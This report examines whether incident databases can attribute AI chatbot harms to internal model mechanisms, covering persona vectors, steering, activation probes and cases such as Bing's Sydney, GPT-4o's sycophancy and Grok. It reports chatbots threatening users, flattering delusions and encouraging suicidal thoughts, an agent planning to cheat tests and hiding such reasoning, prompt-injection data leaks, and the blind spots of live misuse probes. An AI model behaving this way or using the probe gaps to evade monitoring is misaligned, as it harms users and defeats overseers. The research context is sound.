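# Access to internal model evidence when coding incidents with closed AI models

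## What is a mechanism label, and what evidence does it need?

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports about harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. The people who run it gather news stories, screenshots and company statements about each event into a single entry, then categorize the entry so that others can count and compare incidents. Most categories cover things an outsider can observe, such as who built the system, who got hurt and what the system did. A mechanism label names a process inside the model. For example, an entry might say that a chatbot abused a user because a "toxic persona" feature was active. Research on the internals of language models, the systems behind chatbots, has made such labels tempting, but news stories and screenshots do not contain the evidence for them.

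### Incident databases and coding

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database, modelling it on aviation safety records. It covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a copy of the database taken on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, most of them from news and trade media.

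The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 entries in the repository in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database. Some of the 905 are disputes with no obvious injury, such as one over a company training an image generator on a competitor's pictures. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third project, the AI Incidents Monitor, which took no public submissions at the time of that comparison. The two open databases shared only six data fields, and Agarwal and Nene judged that neither had enough detail to identify the causes of an incident.

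Coding means assigning an incident to categories in a fixed scheme. To find out who gets harmed, Richards and colleagues read each incident's description and list of affected parties, then drew up categories such as "user", "employee" and "vulnerable individual". They had two people label the incidents and check each other's work. One incident involved a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. A coder can place that under "user" from a newspaper article, but the article is rarely enough to determine why the chatbot gave the advice.

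Researchers can answer such questions from aviation databases because specialist teams investigate each accident, but AI incident databases have no investigators. Richards and colleagues report that the editors of the AI Incident Database instead invited developers to file responses and planned to have safety experts label the probable technical failure. By March 2025, only 5.8% of the incidents added since the invitations began had a response, and no incident had an expert label.

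Anyone who applies a mechanism label is claiming that a certain internal state was present when the model produced the harmful output, and that this state helped to produce it. An incident tracker (a person or database that records and classifies incidents) usually has no evidence for either claim.

### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers at each layer, for each token, are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers for every token it reads or writes.

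A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed and are the same for every user. Its activations depend on the text it is processing, so they are specific to one conversation, and operators do not normally keep them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run text through it and record its activations. Only the developer and its chosen partners can do this with a closed model, while everyone else can only send it text and receive text back. For *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window that displays a model's internal trait scores. They needed the activation values for this, so they ran Llama-3.1-8B themselves.

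*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the whole training pipeline. Grey-box access covers a deployment's logs, its tool calls and the system prompts in force (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation). Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. The paper's running example is a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can check its logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data played a role. An outside regulator sees the bad advice and has to infer the cause from it. The paper acknowledges that real access is less tidy than these three levels,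 since an investigator may have logs without the system prompt, or weights without the training data. An incident tracker has black-box access at most. Often it has only other people's screenshots and cannot query the version of the model that produced them.

### How researchers make a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that goes with a character trait. The method comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the recipe. A researcher starts with a trait and a short description of it. A second language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to hold it down. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. For each answer the researcher averages the activations at one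 layer over all the tokens, which leaves a single list of numbers, *h*. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the two group averages:

*v* = mean(*h* with trait) − mean(*h* without trait)

Karny and colleagues used a modest amount of data. They collected 400 answers per trait, using five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, and discarded answers that didn't show what the prompt had asked for.

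Take a toy model with three numbers per layer. Two hostile answers have the averages (5, 6, 1) and (3, 4, 3), so the hostile mean is (4, 5, 2). Two civil answers have (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 3), so the civil mean is (1, 1, 2). Subtracting gives *v* = (3, 4, 0), whose length |*v*| is √(9 + 16) = 5. The score of any new reply is its projection onto this direction:

score = *h*·*v* / |*v*|

An early reply with *h* = (2, 1, 7) scores (6 + 4 + 0) / 5 = 2.0. A later reply with *h* = (3, 5, 7) scores (9 + 20 + 0) / 5 = 5.8. The civil mean is 1.4 and the hostile mean is 6.4, so the later reply is close to the hostile group. The third number in both replies, 7, is far outside the range in the sample answers, but it doesn't affect the score because the third number in *v* is zero. A persona vector can therefore fail to detect a very unusual internal state if it is unusual in some other direction.

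The score is also hard to interpret without its scale and a baseline. Karny and colleagues divide by |*v*|² instead of |*v*|, which always puts the two group means 1 apart. Under their formula, the scores 2.0 and 5.8 become 0.4 and 1.16. A coder who found "hostility 1.16" in a company's report would need to know which formula produced it and what the model scores in ordinary use.

Such scores track behaviour. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply, predicts how strongly the trait will appear in that reply. Karny and colleagues tested scores of this kind against system prompts written to call for a trait at levels from 1 to 10. The fit was close for all six of their traits, including empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and romantic behaviour (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But those prompts asked for the trait outright,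 which is an easier test than detecting a trait that appears unprompted in a real conversation.

The recipe also has weaknesses. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that "persona" has no precise definition in this literature. Researchers use the word interchangeably with trait, role and character. The extraction can also fail. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it for 53 traits on two open-weight models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" sample answers, so there was nothing to subtract from. They then took a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model (one trained further on extra data), and it worked in the original. Failure to extract a vector is therefore weak evidence that the trait is missing.

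### Correlation, and the test by steering

A high score shows that an internal state and a behaviour occurred together. To test whether the state contributes to the behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is writing, *h* + α*v*, and observe how the output changes as they raise or lower α. Chen and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Lambert's summary, steering for evil produces slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content delivered with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

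The best-known result on a closed model comes from its developer, OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines why GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field, gives malicious answers in unrelated ones. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a version fine-tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank. To look for the reason, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into components, or features. It had 2.1 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment.

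They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and steered with the top 1,000. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in the training text, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed them. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the set from every aligned one. Researchers name a persona feature by reading the texts that activate it and deciding what they have in common, whereas for a persona vector they choose the trait beforehand.

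The evidence for this feature is both correlational and causal, and is about as good as any in the field. Wang and colleagues say their conditions were favourable because they already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and had the model from both before and after a short round of fine-tuning.

Correlation alone would have been a poor guide to which features cause misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models. They picked about 30 candidate features per model. All had shifted with the fine-tuning, and most had descriptions that sounded relevant, such as manipulation or jailbreaking. Only 20% induced misalignment under steering, and the size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never had an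 effect, so the selection was still far better than chance. But on these figures, a coder who reads that "the manipulation feature rose sharply" should expect that the feature would probably fail the causal test.

A vector's name may also be more specific than its effects justify. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a hallucination vector during fine-tuning, a technique meant to keep the model from learning the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination stayed above 75%. Part of that fall may only have undone damage from the fine-tuning data. Even so, "hallucination" is an awkward label for a direction that shifts refusals more than it shifts hallucination. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that steering Qwen 2.5-7B toward forgiveness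 made its explanations sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving in several games.

Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in a particular conversation. The closest thing to a test of that is to replay the conversation while limiting the suspected internal state, which requires access to the model's weights. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports such replays with open-weight models. Its axis measures how far a model's activations lie from those of its default helpful character. The researchers took conversations that had gone wrong and sent the same user messages again while keeping the activations within the normal range. The new replies did not contain the harmful content.

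### An invented case: the companion that turned hostile

Suppose a start-up sells a companion chatbot that runs on a closed model rented from a large developer. One user talks to it for a whole evening. The chatbot is affectionate for fifty-nine turns (a turn is one message and its reply), but on the sixtieth it calls the user pathetic and threatens to tell their family what they have confided. The user posts screenshots of the last dozen turns, a newspaper reports on them, and the start-up announces that it has "resolved an issue". A coder can record the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the behaviour, but there are at least three possible causes.

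The start-up may have changed the system prompt, perhaps to give the character more edge. A dated copy of the prompt, a log of edits and the time of the conversation can settle most of this, so grey-box access is enough. Activations would add little by themselves. Sun and Zhang showed that instructions to be altruistic raise a model's score on the altruism vector, and an instruction to be harsh would presumably do the same for hostility. A high hostility score at turn sixty therefore fits this explanation, but it fits the other two equally well. Only comparisons can separate the three, and the useful one here is to rerun the conversation with the old prompt.

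Or the developer may have released a new version of the model that week, with fine-tuning that shifted a trait. Version numbers and release dates would show whether the timing fits. The internal evidence would be a comparison like Wang and colleagues', which runs the same texts through the old and the new weights. If fine-tuning caused the shift, it should also appear on unrelated prompts and in the first turns of other people's conversations. Clean results on the developer's ordinary safety tests would not rule this out. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature was already rising when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the behavioural test still found no misalignment.

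The third possibility is that nobody changed anything and the model drifted over a long conversation. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open-weight models. The models stayed near their default character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. For the companion, the evidence would be a turn-by-turn record of activations, with the weights and prompt unchanged, in which the score starts to fall well before turn sixty.

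Lu and colleagues found, however, that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but that the message hardly predicted the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Apparent accumulated drift may therefore be largely a reaction to what the user is writing at that point. An investigator could check this by sending the sixtieth message at the start of a new conversation.

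Sixty turns is also well beyond the range of that experiment, which used frontier models to play the users and tested three models, none of them frontier models. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer sessions, including one of 1,242 turns, but they are coding sessions, and it measures drift from the models' answers. Across 23 models, drift was common but varied greatly between models, so the general tendency of chatbots to drift is weak evidence that this chatbot did.

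The causes can also combine. An update might make the model's default character less stable, so that a long, emotional conversation is enough to shift the model out of it. Both the comparison of old and new weights and the turn-by-turn record would then show an effect, and a coding scheme that allows only one cause would force the coder to omit the other.

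## How far can a transcript alone establish the cause?

The companion case is invented, but coders face the same difficulty with real incidents. Some assign causes anyway, and they do this best when something outside the model changed and someone recorded the change.

### Coding failure causes from public reports

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) accept that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. Their GMF (goals, methods and failures) scheme gives coders a procedure for guessing the cause and a way to mark how sure they are.

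A coder starts with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, because news reports nearly always reveal it. The coder then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses those systems' technology, along with expert knowledge, to infer what technology the new system probably uses. Next, the coder searches for incidents that match on both goal and technology to identify likely failure causes. The coder attaches to each label the passage that supports it, the reasoning behind it, and a modifier, which is "known" if the coder is nearly certain of the label or "potential" if the coder finds it likely.

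No step in this procedure tests the system itself. It also treats earlier labels as evidence for new ones, so a wrong guess about one chatbot can lead to a wrong label for the next.

Researchers and engineers with PhD-level training tried the scheme on 41 incidents. They assigned about 7.4 labels per incident and marked 48.68% of the labels as known. That figure overstates how much they knew about causes because it includes the easy labels for goals. If every goal label was known, only about 39% of the labels for technology and failure causes were known.

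The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to the incident. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a system performs poorly on inputs unlike its training data. Another 24 incidents list it as a potential cause. Coders therefore marked it as nearly certain far more often than as potential, even though they were working mostly from news stories. The label would also fit many errors, whatever happened inside the model.

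These counts seem to conflict with Richards and colleagues' finding that no incident had an expert label. Their copy of the data contained only a table of incidents and a table of news reports, so the labels may have been in a file they did not use.

Still, most entries have no GMF codes. Far more have codes from a general risk scheme developed at MIT, whose five largest categories cover about 950 incidents on the AI Incident Database. The entries for Bing's "Sydney" and Grok, two chatbots discussed below, have machine-assigned MIT codes but no technical failure code.

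*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) is the largest exercise of this kind for recent systems, covering 499 publicly reported incidents. It attributes most of them to how people used the system. That may well be right, since so many reported incidents involve scams and fakes. But outsiders can also see use more easily than other causes, and coders will not count a fault in training that they cannot see.

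### What investigators would need instead

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports contain too little information to establish an incident's cause, and they list the records that would help. One of their examples is Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database codes the cause as "distributional bias". With better records, an investigator might find out whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training feedback.

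Their framework is for agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser, but much of it applies to chatbots. It sorts causes into three kinds.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Records that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code around the model that assembles its input and handles its output) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
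| Contextual | The task, the tools, and the information the agent receives | User prompts, web pages and other inputs, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues define a "cognitive error" as an observable flaw in what the agent writes or does, although the term sounds like a label for an internal mechanism. They do not assume that the agent thinks as a person does. A coder can therefore record that an agent overlooked an error message without claiming anything about its activations.

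A transcript alone is less useful for establishing the cause when two internal explanations predict the same behaviour. In the EchoLeak case, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not decide between these explanations from public information. They would look in the reasoning trace for the answer, though they warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

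They want every incident report to include the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and redacted logs. They also want developers to keep the complete, timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, and a log of changes to training data, learning methods and scaffolding. As an example to follow for how long to keep records, they cite Anthropic, which at the time stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. They would keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as handling money.

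The list does not include activations. Ezell and colleagues discuss access to the model's internals only as a means of reconstructing serious incidents, and suggest on-site visits or special interfaces to give investigators that access. One purpose of reconstruction, they write, is to learn which concepts or features explain the model's behaviour. Under their proposal, investigators would get internal evidence by rerunning the incident, and the logs and version numbers are partly meant to make that possible.

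### Bing's "Sydney", February 2023

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave selected users a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted its confidential instructions and its codename, Sydney, according to the OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). Liu used prompt injection, which means writing a message that overrides a model's existing instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had tweeted the chatbot's rules. When he asked what it knew about him, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to reports collected under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 503*. Another user, Seth Lazar, posted a recording in which the chatbot threatened him, then deleted the message.

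Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying in a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 477* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". It limited its chatbot to five replies in a row.

Before Microsoft limited the length of conversations, any user could have tested whether length was the cause by sending a late message again in a new conversation. The limit fixed the problem but also stopped anyone outside Microsoft from holding a conversation long enough to run that test. There are reasons to doubt that length was the cause. Later results from Lu and colleagues suggest that it may matter less than what the user has just written. In von Hagen's case, the chatbot also seems to have found his tweets through its search tool, and a screenshot of the chat doesn't include the pages it retrieved.

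Outsiders could rule out a change made for the launch as the whole cause of Sydney's behaviour, because the behaviour predated the launch. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the programmer Simon Willison, links to a forum post of 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, also reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch.

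### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

In late April 2025, users found that OpenAI's ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI withdrew the latest update to the model, GPT‑4o. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

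Outsiders could check part of this. The update reached all users by 25 April, complaints followed, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April. If the flattery stopped when the old version returned, the update was very probably responsible. The test is slightly less clear because OpenAI had also changed the system prompt late on 27 April, so conversations from the next day or two reflect both fixes.

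To find out which change in the update caused the problem, someone would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and only OpenAI could do that. Activations might have shown that a flattery direction was more active in the new version than in the old, but not whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data or the memory changes had caused the difference. OpenAI did not mention any internal measurement in its account.

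### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then started discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*. Many other users got the same digression in reply to unrelated questions. That pattern was already good evidence that the cause was some text all the conversations shared.

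xAI confirmed this the next day. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, it said, and it then made the prompt public, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls. The explanation fits the transcripts well. But a prompt published after the repair is no proof of what the prompt contained on 14 May, and only xAI's own records could establish who changed it.

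Grok's answer to Fortune (2025) had given the same explanation, citing an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI". A model's output can sometimes describe such an instruction correctly, because the system prompt is part of the text the model is processing. But a model's account of its own behavior is still poor evidence. In July, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", its replies denied that it had done so, according to a CNBC report collected under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*.

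Musk first attributed the July posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's later, more detailed explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations (removing parts of the prompt and observing what changes). In its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

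This is a proper causal test, and it did not require reading activations, but outsiders could not have run it at the time. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Willison points out that the line about political correctness does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. The published prompt did contain a plausible cause, an instruction to be "politically incorrect", and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler posts to it. A careful outsider could have concluded that this instruction was the cause and missed the lines that xAI identified.

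xAI attributed both incidents to text in the prompt, but the database codes them differently. The May entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, lists "Human" as the main cause and "Intentional" as the intent, while the July entry lists "AI" and "Unintentional". The scheme records which entity the reports present as the cause. The May reports could blame a rogue employee, while the July reports mostly described a chatbot praising Hitler.

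### What a complete transcript leaves out

Even a complete export of a conversation usually lacks the system prompt. People can try to extract it, as Liu did with Bing, but the result is hard to verify. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, Willison could not tell whether the model was refusing, the display was hiding the text, or the model had searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

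The model's reasoning is often missing too, or the user sees only a summary. The full reasoning can be revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite evidence that when developers penalize such thoughts in training, models can learn to leave them out and still misbehave. Even people who read the full reasoning can draw the wrong conclusion, and Anthropic has had to withdraw a claim about what one of its own models believed.

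A product name does not identify the version of a model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, all under that name. Without a date, a reader cannot tell whether a screenshot labelled "GPT-4o" came from the flattering version or another one.

ChatGPT can also carry information from earlier conversations into a new one, so two people who send the same message may get different answers for reasons that neither transcript contains. OpenAI said that this memory feature had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A transcript's reliability also depends on the system that recorded it. Lazar's recording preserved a message that the chatbot's own window no longer displayed, and one OpenAI case involved altered records.

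### When a transcript and a public record are enough

Many users of an incident database don't need internal model evidence. A consistent code for flattery is enough for someone studying how often chatbots flatter vulnerable people. Someone studying whether companies test updates properly needs the dates of the update and the rollback, along with OpenAI's admission that it had no specific test for flattery before the launch. Coding behaviour and documented changes also fits the rules of the AI Incident Database, whose *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires definitions clear enough to resolve disputes between coders.

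Sometimes outsiders can establish the cause as well. According to Platformer, users of X discovered in February 2025 that an update to Grok's system prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. New York Times reporters used xAI's programming interface to run Grok with the system prompts the company had used at different dates, and asked each version the same 41 political questions. By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which is a useful comparison because it runs without those prompts, was much more neutral.

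The best example is Grok 4, which sometimes searched X for Musk's views before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt with a $22.50 account, and the search terms were visible on the screen. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and The Decoder reported that Grok didn't do so for a harmless question about mangoes. Willison concluded that the model probably "knew" that xAI had built it and so looked for the views of the company's owner. Four days later, xAI gave essentially the same explanation (quoted in Willison, 2025) and changed the prompt. Repeated queries, visible tool calls and a public prompt had been enough to find the cause.

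In each of these cases, though, many people could trigger the behaviour within the same few days, using a shared prompt or model version. Other people don't have that opportunity with the companion that turned hostile on its sixtieth turn. Its prompt is private, only one user has seen the preceding fifty-nine turns, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone tries to repeat them.

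## Why are activations not kept, and what would storing them cost?

The servers that ran the companion chatbot computed activations for every token of its sixty turns. A server uses activations only for a moment, then reuses the memory that held them. Unless the developer had set up a system to copy them, the activations were gone before the user took the first screenshot, without anyone deleting them.

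### One request, from prompt to reply

When the user sends the sixtieth message, the start-up's software joins the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message into one text and sends it to the developer. The developer's server splits the text into tokens and passes them to an accelerator, the chip that holds the model's weights and does the arithmetic (usually a GPU, or a TPU at Google).

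The model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, one layer after another. Within a layer, each token can draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes two shorter lists of numbers, a key and a value, from each token's activations. It compares each token with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then combines their values using those weights. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, along with a second update that it computes for each token separately. The next layer needs only the updated residual stream, so the software can overwrite the old one. The activations at layer 20 may last only until layer 21 finishes, a small fraction of a second later.

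The server keeps the keys and values longer than other activations because it uses them to compute every later token. They never change, since they depend only on the current token and the ones before it. Storing them in the KV cache lets the server avoid processing the entire conversation again for each new token.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time. It turns the last token's activations into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and runs it through all the layers, adding its keys and values to the cache. Each pass reuses the memory that held the previous pass's activations.

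When the reply is finished, the server marks the cache's memory as free, and another customer's request soon fills it. Some providers keep the cache for minutes or hours in case the conversation continues, but a persona vector is applied to the residual stream, which the cache doesn't contain. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each layer has 8,192 numbers per token in the residual stream but only 2,048 in the keys and values that the cache stores, so in general nobody can reconstruct a layer's activations from its cache.

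### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have drawn up an order of volatility for AI systems, which ranks evidence from the shortest-lived to the longest-lasting.

| Rank | Evidence | What recovering it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory, including activations and the KV cache | Usually, recording tools installed before the incident |
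| 2 | The full text given to the model, with system prompt and retrieved documents | Logging or interception at the server |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A capture running at the time |
| 4 | Main memory of the server and of the software that runs an agent | Memory forensics, which copes poorly with AI software |
| 5 | Server logs | Whether anyone had turned logging on |
| 6 | The document store that the system searches | A copy made before the documents change |
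| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory | Whether the agent's software writes them |
| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints | Access to the developer's copies |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | Usually, the original developer's cooperation |

Their practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if less volatile evidence would explain more. This rarely helps with activations, because they are normally gone by the time anyone knows of an incident.

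Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out a mismatch between how long evidence lasts and who can get it. The durable evidence at the bottom of the list often explains a cause best, but it usually stays with the developer. The short-lived evidence at the top exists only if someone had arranged to capture it. The party that first suffers the harm is therefore often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it. In the companion case, only the developer could have copied the activations.

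The order is a proposal that nobody has yet tried on a set of real investigations. It is also based on the assumption that activations are lost unless they are recorded while the model runs, although a developer with the right weights and text may be able to recompute them.

### Developers do read activations in live products

At least two large developers run probes on live traffic, which read the activations before they are discarded. A probe is a small classifier that takes in activations and outputs a score. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

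The accuracy of Google's probes is better documented. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognize requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model, and only for the user's input tokens, so they would not detect a hostile reply unless it was included in the next prompt.

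The simplest probe in the study gives each token a score and averages them. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some of them about a million tokens long, because averaging diluted the signal. For example, if 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt belong to an attack and score +10, while the rest score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. The probe the team selected takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest, which in this example would be +10. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

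The same thing could happen to a persona score. If a developer reported the companion's average hostility over the evening, a coder could miss that the sixtieth turn was hostile because the other fifty-nine were affectionate. The coder would need the score for each turn, or at least the maximum and the rule used to compute it.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with a more expensive method, having a language model judge every prompt. Their measure of error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than with either alone, though the error bars were wide.

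The probe was much weaker against some attacks, missing 26% of those that built up over several turns and 42% of those that a second model had rewritten as stories. According to Kramár and colleagues, the findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Those live probes may differ in design or error rates from the ones in the study.

Anthropic's probes also read the model's replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At each token *t*, the basic probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

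*p*ₜ = σ(*w*·*h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, from one or more layers, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the raw scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token doesn't cause a harmless exchange to be labelled harmful.

A high score only sends the exchange to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate model that reads the text. An earlier version of the system, without probes, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without acting on the results. It cost about a fortieth as much as having one classifier model read every exchange.

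Anthropic has also announced live use, which that test alone would not show. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying probes to monitor Claude's internal activity as it responds, and SC Media described the probes as specific to cyber misuse. *Section 3*, which summarizes part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists three categories of cyber activity that probes monitor in that model.

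All of these probes are meant to detect dangerous requests or dangerous help. A companion that insults its user would probably not trigger any of them, and if it did, the score would not measure hostility. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) doesn't establish whether the company runs probes on live traffic. It reports that OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, but it defines good monitoring by what a monitor can detect from a model's reasoning and actions, which are both visible in text.

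### Monitors that turn activations into text

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. A newer kind of tool describes activations in ordinary language, which would be far more useful for investigating an incident that nobody had foreseen.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such a tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description only. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which is meant to ensure that the description carries real information about the activation.

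But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. The descriptions did become more informative during training in three Claude models, and the researchers checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Still, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that these tools regularly make up specific details. If one of them described the companion as "planning to humiliate the user", an investigator would need to test that description before treating it as a finding.

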